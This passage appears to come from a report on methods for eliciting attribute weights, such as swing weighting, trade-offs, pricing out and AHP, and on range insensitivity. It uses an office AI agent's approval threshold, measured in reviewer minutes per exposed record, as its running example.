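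This makes rank-based weights risky for an approval rule, even where they work well for choosing between options. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight ways of turning a ranking into weights against a large sample of weights that people had given in real applications. The sum reciprocal method came closest on average. One of the study's measures, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights, counts an error of 0.04 the same whichever weight it affects. In an approval rule, an error of 0.04 in the weight on reviewer time does far more damage than the same error in the weight on records.

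Rank-based weights may still be useful as a first draft. SMART Vaccines, US National Academies software for comparing possible new vaccines, starts with rank-order centroid weights, which users then adjust with sliders. An office manager could do the same, as long as she looked at the rates in minutes while moving the sliders.

A person may also be able to give more than a ranking but not an exact number, so Troffaes and Sahlin let people give bounds. The manager might say that getting the $2,000 back is better than a 40% chance of undoing the leak but worse than a 60% chance. Money then gets between 40 and 60 points. Each answer rules out some sets of weights, and the analyst calculates the results for all the sets that remain.

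Their worked example uses hypothetical judgments to compare six responses to an invasive species in a body of water on five attributes. For example, the weight on harm to other wildlife has bounds of 0.36 and 0.43, and the weight on cost has bounds of 0.04 and 0.08. Each response's chance of success also has bounds. The response that combines draining the water, dredging it and sieving out the animals scores between 0.38 and 0.57. Four of the other responses score below 0.38 even at their best, so the analyst can drop them. Removing the animals mechanically scores between 0.23 and 0.47, which overlaps with the range for dredging, so the analyst can't tell from these answers which of the two is better.

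The same thing happens with the office agent if the manager keeps the leak at 100 points but will say only that reviewer time deserves between 20 and 30. A point is then worth 20 to 30 minutes of reviewer time, and exposing a record counts as 10 to 15 minutes. With the threshold at 375 minutes, the agent can send an email without asking if it puts up to 25 records at risk, and it should ask for approval at 38 or more. Between 26 and 37 records, the manager's answers don't settle whether it should ask. The deployer can have the agent ask in that range or go back to the manager for narrower bounds. The bounds on reviewer time are the best ones to narrow first, because they widen the range for every other harm.

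Troffaes and Sahlin's version also helps with a common criticism of swing weighting, that it uses only extreme comparisons. In their example, each comparison starts from an outcome where everything is at its best and worsens one attribute by a third of its range. They consider such small changes easier to compare. For the office agent, the analyst could ask about an otherwise normal day on which the agent exposes 20 records, loses $200, misleads 5 people, destroys an hour's work or takes up an hour of review. Each of these is a tenth of the range, so with straight-line value functions the points should match those for the full swings. If they don't, the manager may need curved value functions, or she may be reacting to the size of the numbers. The method needs exact value functions, and it works only for harms that can be added together.

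### A screening study with invented experts

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, used swing weighting to compare three classifiers that predict from US national survey answers whether someone has ever misused prescription opioids. To get the weights, they made up five experts and their points. They say clearly that the experts are hypothetical, although some table captions refer to a clinical expert panel.

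The points apply to three measures of a classifier's performance, not directly to its errors. Sensitivity (0.30 to 0.80 in the study) is the share of people with a history of misuse that the classifier finds. Specificity (0.70 to 0.98) is the share of people without such a history that it clears. The area under the curve, or AUC (0.55 to 0.85), measures how well it ranks the first group above the second.

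An analyst can turn these points into rates, just as with the office agent. The test data covered 226 people with a history of misuse and 1,711 without. Moving sensitivity from its worst to its best level would find 113 more cases, and moving specificity would prevent about 479 false alarms. Leaving the AUC points aside, the last column shows how many false alarms each invented expert would accept to avoid missing one case:

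| Invented expert | AUC points | Sensitivity points | Specificity points | False alarms per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction specialist | 50 | 100 | 40 | 10.6 |
| Primary care doctor | 60 | 100 | 55 | 7.7 |
| Epidemiologist | 100 | 70 | 70 | 4.2 |
| Quality officer | 45 | 60 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Patient advocate | 35 | 100 | 30 | 14.1 |

The quality officer is supposed to put avoiding false alarms first, but the officer's points imply that a missed case is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Washton and Toma don't report these ratios. When they trained two of the classifiers, they weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm, a figure they didn't derive from the points. Four of the five experts' points imply a higher ratio. Real experts who saw the ratios might have changed their points or objected to the figure of three.

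Washton and Toma used the weights to score and rank the classifiers, not to decide when a classifier should pass a case to a doctor. The five sets of weights averaged 0.28 for AUC, 0.44 for sensitivity and 0.29 for specificity. A classifier with a tuned decision threshold scored highest at 0.672, followed by RUSBoost at 0.660 and an untuned classifier at 0.622. The average weights fall within limits the researchers had set beforehand from their own reasoning about opioid misuse. They present this as support for the weights, but the support is weak because they wrote both the limits and the experts' answers.

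Washton and Toma also multiplied the weights by the raw measures. The invented experts rated swings over specific ranges, such as 0.30 to 0.80, so each measure should score 0 at the bottom of its range and 1 at the top before weighting. Washton and Toma report that the tuned classifier stays in first place across the full range of the experts' weights. With the quality officer's weights, it leads RUSBoost by 0.732 to 0.731 on the raw measures, but RUSBoost leads by 0.557 to 0.543 when the measures are rescaled to the ranges in the questions.

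## Pairwise trade-offs and pricing in money or minutes

With swing weighting, the analyst works out exchange rates from the points the office manager gives. In the trade-off method, which Keeney and Raiffa described in their 1976 book, the manager makes the exchange herself by comparing two outcomes that differ on only two attributes. The analyst changes the level of one attribute until the manager finds the outcomes equally bad.

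### Finding the point of indifference

Take records and reviewer time. The analyst asks which is worse, 200 exposed records or 600 minutes of review, and the manager says the records. The analyst then describes two outcomes that are otherwise identical:

- In outcome A, the agent exposes 200 records and nobody spends any time on review.
- In outcome B, the agent exposes x records and review takes 600 minutes.

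With x at 100, she would rather have B. With x at 180, she would rather have A. After a few more tries, she can't choose between them at 150, so the two outcomes do equal harm. If w₁ is the weight on records, w₂ is the weight on reviewer time and the value functions are straight lines, then

w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0 = w₁ × 0.75 + w₂ × 1

This gives w₁ = 4w₂. Reviewer time has a weight of 600 minutes, so records have a weight of 2,400 minutes, or 12 minutes per record. Her swing points gave the same rate.

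The analyst adjusts the number of records because records matter more to the stakeholder than review time. Matching 200 records with review time alone would take 2,400 minutes, four times the range. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) notes that the analyst needs to know which attribute ranks higher to avoid answers outside the range.

Small differences in where she stops change the rate a lot. If she had settled on 140 records, 600 minutes would equal 60 records, or 10 minutes per record. At 160, the rate would be 15 minutes per record.

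The calculation also depends on the shape of the value function, although the points in swing weighting do not. Suppose the manager thinks the first few records do most of the damage, so that 150 records score 0.85 instead of 0.75. Her answer of 150 then gives records a weight of 600 / 0.15 = 4,000 minutes. The equation works for any levels, so the analyst can ask about amounts the agent will meet, which is safer. For example, the analyst could ask how many minutes of review would be as bad as exposing 20 records. An answer of 240 gives 12 minutes per record. An answer of 600 gives 30, and suggests that the straight line is wrong for small leaks.

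Weighting five attributes takes at least four such comparisons. But four answers always produce a set of weights, even if one is wrong, so the analyst needs extra questions to catch mistakes. Suppose the manager says that 600 minutes of review is as bad as exposing 50 records, and also as bad as losing $1,000. Exposing 50 records should then be as bad as losing $1,000. If the analyst asks her what dollar loss would be as bad as exposing 50 records and she says $700, at least one of her three answers has to change.

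Comparing every pair of five attributes takes ten questions. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) gives the number of comparisons as one reason the trade-off method is more demanding than rating methods. A shorter version, the best-worst trade-off, takes seven. As Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) explain in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, the person compares the most important attribute with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. A computer then finds the weights that keep the largest gap between stated and final ratios as small as possible. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei also found that using only the most important or only the least important attribute as the reference shifts the weights.

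Suppose the manager's answers imply that the full range of records counts twice as much as money, money three times as much as reviewer time, and records four times as much as reviewer time. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that records count six times as much as reviewer time. The computer compromises on ratios of 1.65, 2.65 and 4.35, which moves each ratio by 0.35 and puts a record at about 13 minutes, a rate the manager never gave. The best-worst trade-off includes a consistency check, so the analyst can show her the conflict and let her revise her answers before the computer calculates a compromise.

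The analyst can also save effort by stopping early. *FITradeoff*, the procedure in *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models*, runs trade-off questions only until one option is clearly best or the person can't answer any more. If the office agent only ever sent one kind of email, which could expose 20 records, the manager would just have to say whether exposing 20 records is worse than the threshold of 375 minutes of review. But the agent will face many combinations of harms that nobody can list in advance, so the analyst can stop early only on harms too small to come near the threshold.

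### Stating a price

In pricing out, a person states directly how much money or reviewer time she would give up to avoid a harm. Economists use a survey version, contingent valuation, to value policy effects that have no market price. Carlson, Ripberger and colleagues applied it to used nuclear fuel in *Contingent Valuation and the Policymaking Process* (2016).

Suppose the analyst asks the office manager how much company money she would spend to keep one record from going to the wrong person, and she says $5. Her swing points imply that an hour of review is worth $100, so $5 is equivalent to 3 minutes. But they also imply that a record is worth 12 minutes, or $20. With the threshold at 375 minutes, the agent would ask for approval at 32 or more records if each counts as 12 minutes, and at 126 or more if each counts as 3.

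The interviewer should find out why the two answers differ instead of averaging them, because the manager would have no reason to defend the average of 7.5 minutes. The first thing to check is the conversion from dollars to minutes. The answers agree only if she values an hour of review at $25 instead of $100, so that $5 equals 12 minutes. If she rejects that rate, the conversion can't explain the whole gap.

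The interviewer then asks what she had in mind when she gave each answer. For the $5 answer, she may have pictured one work email address reaching a stranger who deletes it. For the swing points, she may have pictured the whole client file leaking, followed by a fine. If she counted a $1,000 fine for the leak of 200 records, the fine accounts for $5 of the $20 per record. It belongs under money, so her swing rate drops to $15 per record.

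The interviewer should also check the $5 figure against a leak of the whole file. At $5 a record, she should refuse to spend more than $1,000 to stop that leak. If she says she would spend up to $3,000, she has priced a record at $15, which agrees with the corrected swing rate. At $100 an hour, $15 is 9 minutes per record, and the agent asks for approval at 42 records or more. The interviewer should still ask whether she would have someone spend 9 minutes to protect one record, because she may have sensible views about money but not have formed any about minutes yet.

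The answers won't always agree. If she still says $5 when thinking about one record and $15 when thinking about 200, the harm may not be proportional to the number of records, and the analyst should change the value function. If she gives different prices for the same leak, the interviewer can record both as bounds.

Pricing out works less well with people who don't accept money as compensation for the harm. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents. Their willingness to accept a repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy. Offering them annual rebates did not significantly reduce opposition. A client asked to price a leaked medical file may react the same way. The manager can price the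 leak more easily because she is deciding how to spend company money, but her price may not be right for the client.

### Estimating the rate from choices

People can also reveal an exchange rate without stating a number. The analyst shows each respondent pairs of outcomes and asks only which outcome in each pair is less bad. For example, outcome A exposes 30 records and takes 60 minutes of review, while outcome B exposes 10 records and takes 240 minutes. A statistical model then estimates how much each record and each minute affected the choices. Researchers have used choices like these to value health states and features of electricity supply.

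The usual choice is a logit model. It gives each outcome a score, U, which falls as the outcome gets worse:

U = −0.06 × records − 0.005 × minutes

The chance that a respondent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(U_B − U_A))

The two coefficients, −0.06 and −0.005, are invented for this example. In a real survey, the analyst would pick the pair that makes the respondents' actual choices most likely. Outcome A scores −2.1 and outcome B scores −1.8, so the model predicts that 57% of respondents will choose B and 43% A.

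Dividing the coefficients gives 0.06 / 0.005 = 12, so exposing one record lowers the score as much as 12 minutes of review. Outcome B takes 180 extra minutes of review but avoids exposing 20 records, which is worth 240 minutes at this rate, so B is better by 60 minutes. If B took 240 extra minutes, the model would predict an even split between the two outcomes.

The coefficients can't be interpreted on their own because their size also depends on how carefully respondents answer. If respondents answer more carelessly, both coefficients move towards zero, perhaps to −0.03 and −0.0025, but their ratio is still 12. Careless answers make the estimate less certain without necessarily changing it. A consistent shortcut does more damage. If a respondent always picks the outcome with fewer exposed records, whatever the review time, the analyst learns only that the respondent values avoiding an exposed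 record above the highest rate in the survey.

This approach suits a large group because each question takes seconds, nobody has to think about weights, and hundreds of clients and employees can answer online. Regression may also reduce one bias. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, weights from a regression procedure adjusted to changes in an attribute's range better than direct ratios did, though still not fully.

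But respondents never see the 12-minute rate, and someone who chose quickly between pairs might reject it if she knew the agent would apply it to every email. The estimate can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents would spend 3 minutes to protect a record and half would spend 21, a single logit model gives a rate in between that may suit neither group. A deployer can deal with both problems by estimating separate rates for different groups, then showing the results to some members of each group and asking if they would defend them.

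An older variant has people judge whole options one at a time. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) used regression to derive weights from ten and fifteen such judgments and compared them with weights from trade-offs and other methods. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the methods ranked the options similarly even though the weights differed. Similar rankings are little help in setting an approval rule.

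### Ratios of importance

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, a person says which of two attributes is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. On this scale, 3 means slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The person rates every pair, and a calculation turns these ratios into weights. The best-worst method uses the same kind of rating for fewer pairs. The best-worst trade-off uses the same pairs as the best-worst method, but with points of indifference instead of importance ratings.

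Saying how many times more important one harm is than another doesn't determine an exchange rate unless the ranges being compared are specified. Suppose the office manager says that privacy is four times as important as reviewer time. If she means exposing 200 records compared with spending 600 minutes, a record is worth 12 minutes. If she means exposing 5,000 records compared with spending the same 600 minutes, a record is worth about half a minute.

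Studies still often ask only how important each criterion is. Schey, Postma and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Preferences for Criteria in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, had 120 people divide 100% among criteria for judging drugs for rare diseases. These participants gave treatment safety 12% on average, while ten experts gave it 20%. Most criteria had no stated best and worst levels. The experts may care more about safety, or they may have pictured worse side effects. We can't tell from the percentages how much extra risk either group would accept for a more effective drug.

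Even if an analyst adds ranges to AHP questions, the weights still depend on the numbers assigned to the verbal labels. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested an alternative scale on which "strongly more important" means 2.33 instead of the usual 5. If the manager said that 200 records were "strongly more important" than 600 minutes, each record would be worth 15 minutes on the usual scale and 7 on the alternative. In their experiment, people chose each phrase about equally often on both scales, which suggests that they paid little attention to the numbers behind the words.

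### What happened when researchers compared the methods

The most relevant comparison is *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991). In this study, 200 people weighted attributes for evaluating nuclear waste sites in the United States, using direct ratios of importance, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out. The researchers checked whether each person's rankings and numbers agreed within a method (internal consistency), whether different methods gave similar weights (convergent validity), and whether the weights matched those of managers at the Department of Energy (external validity).

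| Method | Consistency within the method | Agreement with the other methods | Agreement with the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratios | Quite consistent | Fair | Poor enough to cast doubt on its usefulness |
| Swing weighting | Quite consistent | Fair | Poor enough to cast doubt on its usefulness |
| Trade-offs | Worst of the four | Not an outlier | Not as good as pricing out |
| Pricing out | Better than trade-offs | An outlier | Best of the four |

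Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that direct ratios and swing weighting agreed with each other most closely, while the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method. So a gap like the one between the office manager's $5 and her swing points should not surprise an analyst. Borcherding and colleagues recommend using careful, interactive questioning to make trade-offs more consistent, and combining trade-offs with pricing out.

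Their case for pricing out depends on treating the managers' weights as a standard. Those weights came from a real decision. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) describes how the department used the analysis to help choose three of five sites for detailed study, at up to $1 billion each. The managers knew the subject and worked for the department making the choice, so agreement with their weights is some evidence for pricing out. But according to *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting* (Weiner and Quiggle), there were only five managers, and construction costs drove their results for the period before a repository closes.

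Weiner and Quiggle repeated the analysis with 15 environmental studies students. The students took what the researchers call "an entirely different view of cost", and some could not imagine a maximum acceptable cost. For the period before closure, Yucca Mountain ranked first of the five sites under the managers' judgments and third under the students'. The study was small, with as few as three students behind each judgment, and it changed some of the scales. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that the managers' weights were correct and not just their own.

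Pricing out may also have had an advantage in this test, because people who state every answer in dollars may pay more attention to cost, as the managers did. If so, the close match reflects a shared focus on money, and pricing out might match Nevada residents' weights less closely. Weights from a public survey could also serve as a benchmark. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project that obtained weights for waste management this way.

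The same doubt would apply to a test with AI agents. If pricing out reproduced the office manager's views best, the result would help a deployer who had already decided that her views should count, but it wouldn't show that clients would accept her rate for their records.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen investigated why weighting methods disagree. They recruited 407 people, mostly students, over the internet. Each participant compared three jobs or careers of their own choosing on two to five attributes, using five methods in random order: direct weighting, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and one version of the AHP. For 69% of participants, all five methods ranked the same option first.

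The weights differed more. Among participants whose AHP questions used the standard scale and didn't show the ranges, the AHP gave the most important attribute an average of 3.76 times the weight of the next one, compared with 1.56 times for SMART, 1.45 for swing weighting and 1.36 for trade-offs. If records and reviewer time were those two attributes for the office agent, the AHP would value a record at about 11 minutes of reviewer time and swing weighting at about 4. Trade-offs, swing weighting and direct weighting gave similar ratios on average, although one person's ratios could still differ widely between them.

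The researchers attribute this to people choosing from a small set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. Someone with two attributes might give them 100 and 80 points, then give a third 50. The ratio of highest to lowest rises from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer. Some people may be using numbers only to show the order of the attributes. If the office manager rounded the 25 points for reviewer time to 20 or 30, a record would be worth 15 or 10 minutes instead of 12.

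The trade-off answers were often inconsistent, especially when there were more attributes. Only 36 of 373 participants were perfectly consistent, and all of them had treated every attribute as equally important. Consistent answers may therefore come from someone who avoided making trade-offs, which is a reason not to judge methods by consistency alone. Another 35 participants gave answers that implied a weight of zero for an attribute. For example, a participant might say that a job with the best possible salary and the worst career prospects is no better than one with the worst of both.

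The trade-off method would probably produce better results in an interview. Participants worked alone, got no feedback on consistency and couldn't change their answers after finishing a method. They also had to imagine attributes such as job security on a continuous scale, which the researchers admit may have been too demanding. In an interview, an analyst could have asked the office manager whether $2,000 was really worth nothing to her.

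Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can choose whichever method they like, as long as they ask more questions than they need and use more than one method. But the method can determine whether an agent with an approval rule asks, so a deployer should look at the disagreement between methods in minutes. If the manager's trade-offs still give 12 minutes per record after discussion and her price still gives 9, the agent can send emails that put up to 31 records at risk and should ask from 42 upwards. Between those numbers, the two weights lead to different decisions. Asking takes 3 minutes each time, which the deployer can compare with the time another interview would take.

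## Range insensitivity and its effect on weights

The office manager's rate of 12 reviewer minutes per record comes from the 100 points she gave to undoing a leak of 200 records. Suppose she would also have given 100 points to undoing a leak of 100 records, or of 1,000, because she was only thinking that leaks are bad. Then the rate depends mostly on where the analyst chose to end the range, rather than on her views. Range insensitivity is this tendency to leave a weight nearly unchanged when the range of its attribute changes. Monat reviewed the research and concluded that people adjust their weights too little, often by a wide margin.

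### How a weight should follow its range

If the value function is a straight line from 0 to R, a level x scores x/R and adds w × x/R to the total harm. One unit of the attribute therefore costs w/R. If the analyst changes the range to R′ and the person's view of one unit stays the same, the new weight w′ has to satisfy w′/R′ = w/R, so

w′ = w × R′/R

Halving a harm's range must halve its weight relative to the other harms. For records, a weight of 2,400 minutes over a range of 200 records is 12 minutes per record, so a range of 100 records needs a weight of 1,200 minutes to give the same rate. In points, the weight for records should drop from 100 to 50 while the other harms keep their points. The normalised weight falls by less than half, from 0.417 to 0.263, because the total number of points falls too.

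Swing weighting hides this adjustment in the score for records, because the top swing always gets 100 points. With a range of 100 records, undoing the leak should tie with recovering the $2,000 at 100. Misled outsiders should then rise to 80, and rework and reviewer time to 50 each. An analyst who sees 100 next to records on both forms therefore has to check the other scores to tell whether the manager adjusted.

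Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, derived a rule that also works for curved value functions. The analyst picks two levels that lie in both ranges, divides the difference between their old scores by the difference between their new scores, and multiplies the old weight by the result to get the new weight. Suppose the manager thinks the first records exposed do most of the damage, so exposing 100 records scores 0.7 on the old scale. It scores 1 on the new scale, so the weight should fall only to 0.7 × 2,400 = 1,680 minutes. An analyst who assumed a straight line would expect 1,200 and, if the manager answered 1,680, would wrongly conclude that she had adjusted too little.

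### One email and two forms

Suppose the analyst prints a range of 0 to 100 records on the form, and the manager fills in the same points as before. The weight per exposed record rises from 12 minutes to 24. The agent is about to send an email that has a 1% chance of going to the wrong address, which would expose 20 records. A 3-minute review stops 80% of these errors. With the original form, a review prevents an expected 0.01 × 0.8 × 240 = 1.92 minutes of harm, less than the review takes, so the agent sends the email. With the new form, it prevents 3.84 minutes, so the agent asks for approval, although neither the email nor the manager's opinion of leaks has changed.

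If she made half the required cut, to 75 points, a record would count as 18 minutes. A review would save 2.88 minutes, so the agent would narrowly favor going ahead without asking.

Von Nitzsch and Weber devised the range sensitivity index to measure how much of the required adjustment people make. The version in Monat's appendix uses the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w), which equal the attribute's points divided by the points of all the others. The index is

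RSI = (m_obs − 1) / (m_req − 1)

Here m_obs is the odds after the range changes divided by the odds before, and m_req is what that ratio should be. For records, the odds start at 100/140 and should fall to 50/140, so m_req is 0.5. If the manager gives records 75 points, m_obs is 0.75 and the index is (0.75 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if she changes nothing, 1 if she adjusts fully, and negative if she moves the weight the wrong way.

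The index uses the first weight as the correct baseline for measuring the second. But if the manager would give 100 points regardless of the range, the 12-minute rate is as arbitrary as the 24-minute one.

### What the experiments found

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant, using Edwards's SMART procedure. The students then did both tasks again with one range changed, for example from 0 to 20 break-ins a year to 0 to 15. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. The 20 students who followed the procedure produced 40 new weights for the changed attributes. Nineteen of these moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Only one was exactly right. The required changes were small, though, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden a modest adjustment.

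A second experiment made the task much simpler. The researchers told 69 students that fuel economy mattered twice as much as a car's weight when the cars ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. They then doubled every car's mileage, so the range became 20 to 60. The ratio of the importance weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. In one group of 34 students, 24 said the importance weights shouldn't change. The researchers told the other group that a change was needed, and 14 of those students lowered the ratio while seven raised it.

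Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been sensible. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves about 667 gallons of fuel, but going from 20 to 60 saves only about 333, so a student who thought about fuel bills had a good reason to lower the weight. The researchers had set the scores so that each extra mile per gallon was worth the same, which makes 4:1 the right answer under their instructions. The students may not have accepted that assumption.

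Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), which reports two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, while swing weights and trade-offs responded, but less than they should have. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer proposes that weights follow the range more closely when the task makes people compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another.

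Monat gives two figures for how much people adjusted their weights in von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. In his table, the indices range from 0.17 to 0.75 and average 0.34, but in his text he says people typically adjusted half as much as theory requires. The table also lists an average of 0.34 for a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

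The difference is large enough to affect the 20-record email. When the range is halved, an index of s leaves the rate at 12 × (2 − s) minutes per record:

| Adjustment | Index | Minutes per record | Harm a review saves (minutes) | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 3.84 | Yes |
| Direct ratings, Fischer | 0.12 | 22.6 | 3.61 | Yes |
| Von Nitzsch and Weber, average in Monat's table | 0.34 | 19.9 | 3.19 | Yes |
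| Von Nitzsch and Weber, Monat's text | About 0.5 | 18 | 2.88 | No |
| Swing weighting, Fischer | 0.62 | 16.6 | 2.65 | No |
| Trade-offs, Fischer | 0.63 to 0.78 | 16.4 to 14.6 | 2.63 to 2.34 | No |
| Full | 1 | 12 | 1.92 | No |

The agent asks whenever the index is below about 0.44. Even at 0.62, where it correctly sends this email without asking, it would start asking at 23 records instead of 32. The experiments were not about data leaks, and nobody has measured the index for harms done by an agent, so the table only shows how much the answer could vary.

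Other studies in Monat's review had mixed results. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no range sensitivity in five of six experiments. Levin, Kim and Corry (1976) had students judge other students' performance from two exam grades, and the weights on the exams stayed the same when the range of grades changed. Goldstein (1990) found that graduate students adjusted their weights when the range of apartment rents changed, but did not check whether they adjusted enough. Stewart and Ely (1984) used swing weighting to judge the results of pollution control and still found a serious failure to adjust, which is a reason not to rely on Fischer's 0.62.

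These failures don't always lead to bad choices between options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights led to a different top choice than the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. Monat constructed an example of a bad choice, in which three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100 and the cheapest is no better than the others on anything except price. A buyer who normally gives price a weight of 0.7 should cut that weight to 0.179 for such a narrow range. With an index of 0.62, the buyer cuts it only to 0.507, and the cheapest car ranks first. An approval rule is more sensitive to these errors than a ranking, because any error in the weight moves the point at which the agent asks.

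### Why people don't adjust

One explanation is that people already have their own range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point out that people can rank attributes by importance before anyone has described the options, so they may be picturing a plausible set of options. If the office manager always imagines the whole 200-person client file leaking, her 100 points are right for a range of 200 people, even if the form gives a different range. The analyst could then ask what she imagined and use that as the range.

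Beattie and Baron's sixth experiment fits this explanation. It used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they had to rely on the range they were given, and their weights did respond strongly to it. A deployer should expect something similar with an invented five-point scale for reputational damage. Stakeholders may adjust their weights well to its endpoints, but only because they have no independent idea of what the levels mean.

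Another explanation is that the weight expresses a general attitude rather than a trade-off. Stewart and Ely drew this conclusion from their swing weights. Beattie and Baron suggested that people have a "true weight" for each attribute that stays the same across situations and may have a moral basis. Monat adds that changing a weight can feel like admitting that one's values depend on the situation. A manager who believes that privacy comes first may not want to give it fewer points because the form mentions a smaller leak. In that case, asking her what range she had in mind won't help, because she wasn't thinking of any amount.

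Von Nitzsch and Weber tested the idea of a mental range by asking people for weights over an "intuitive range". These weights were no better than weights for the ranges the researchers set. That counts against the first explanation, though Monat objects that the researchers never asked people for the best and worst levels they could imagine. He has some evidence that people look beyond the options in front of them. When he asked 42 people to rate the food at two restaurants, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. But they were giving scores, so this doesn't show that people use the same mental range when they give weights.

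Both explanations may be true of the same person. The manager might have a clear picture of losing money, because she has handled bad invoices, but only a general attitude to privacy.

### Global scales and importance weights

Since people resist changing their weights, Monat proposes keeping the scales fixed. A local scale runs from the worst to the best option under consideration, so cars costing $23,100, $23,000 and $22,900 score 0, 5 and 10 on price. A global scale runs between endpoints that a person takes from experience, ambition or imagination. If $31,000 is a terrible price and $18,000 an excellent one, all three cars score between 6 and 6.3. These endpoints don't change when the options do, so the person can keep using the same importance weights.

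He tested this with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who compared those three cars on price, fuel economy, performance and style. The most expensive car was clearly the best on everything but price. The middle car beat the cheapest by one mile per gallon and one point of style, and cost $100 more. With global scales and importance weights, all 42 people's answers ranked the most expensive car first and the middle one second. With local scales and swing weights, 41 sets of answers still ranked the most expensive car first, but six ranked the cheapest above the middle one. Two thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights.

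Monat counts those six rankings as mistakes, but someone might reasonably prefer to save $100. The weights are more persuasive evidence. Where the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight for the $200 price range was 0.33, barely below the median importance weight of 0.36, whereas the median swing weight was 0.11 where they agreed. So a minority seem to have applied their general view of price to a very small price difference. Monat describes eliciting the importance weights first, which may have made this more likely.

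Importance weights on a global scale still depend on the scale's endpoints, which is a problem for the proposal. The price that participants considered very poor ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Two buyers might both give price a weight of 0.4 and fuel economy a weight of 0.2, with fuel economy running from 18 to 36 miles per gallon and an excellent price of $18,000. These weights imply that one extra mile per gallon is worth about $360 to a buyer whose worst price is $31,000, and about $1,170 to a buyer whose worst price is $60,000. Either the buyers really value fuel economy that differently, or at least one of them gave a weight that doesn't fit the endpoints.

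Monat answers that people unconsciously have the right endpoints in mind when they give importance weights, though he says this still needs testing. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested a version of the same approach in 1978, in which people judge importance separately and the scales cover a plausible set of options. They noted that nobody knew how to set the scales.

Monat also doubts that analysts should combine global scales with swing weights, because he thinks this corrects for the range twice. Under the additive model it doesn't, because the score gives an outcome's position within the range and the swing weight gives the value of the whole range, and the calculation needs both. Using swing questions with fixed ranges keeps what is useful in his proposal, because nobody has to change their weights every time the options change.

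### Choosing ranges for an agent

An approval system already needs fixed ranges, because it has to score every action the agent might take rather than just a short list of cars. The office agent's endpoints come from facts about the system, such as its payment card limit, so Monat would call its scales constrained global scales. The narrow ranges that caused trouble in his experiments are therefore unlikely. The greater danger is a range so wide that ordinary harms look negligible.

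If the agent gains access to a file on 5,000 people and the deployer extends the range to match, the weight on records must rise from 2,400 minutes to 60,000 to keep each record at 12 minutes. If the manager's points stay the same, each record drops to 0.48 minutes. Sending a stranger the entire old 200-person file then counts as 96 minutes of harm, below the threshold of 375, so the agent wouldn't ask for approval. With an index of 0.12, the same leak counts as about 372 minutes and the agent still wouldn't ask. With an index of 0.62, it would start asking at 50 records.

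Even a careful manager would find it awkward to adjust her weights fully to the ranges. If the leak of 5,000 records gets 100 points, reviewer time should get one. If she gave it two, every other harm would equal half as many reviewer minutes.

A deployer can avoid this by keeping the range at 200 records permanently, so that the agent always asks before an action that could expose more. The agent would then make some unnecessary requests. For an action that goes wrong once in a thousand times, the approval rule at 12 minutes per record requires a request only from 313 records, so requests between 201 and 312 records would be unnecessary. This matters little if such actions are rare.

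The range for reviewer time needs the most care, because an error there changes how much every other harm counts. If the form listed a range of 300 minutes instead of 600 and the manager still gave reviewer time 25 points, every other harm would count half as much. The total for the earlier email that could do three kinds of harm would fall from 396 minutes to 198, and the agent would send it without asking.

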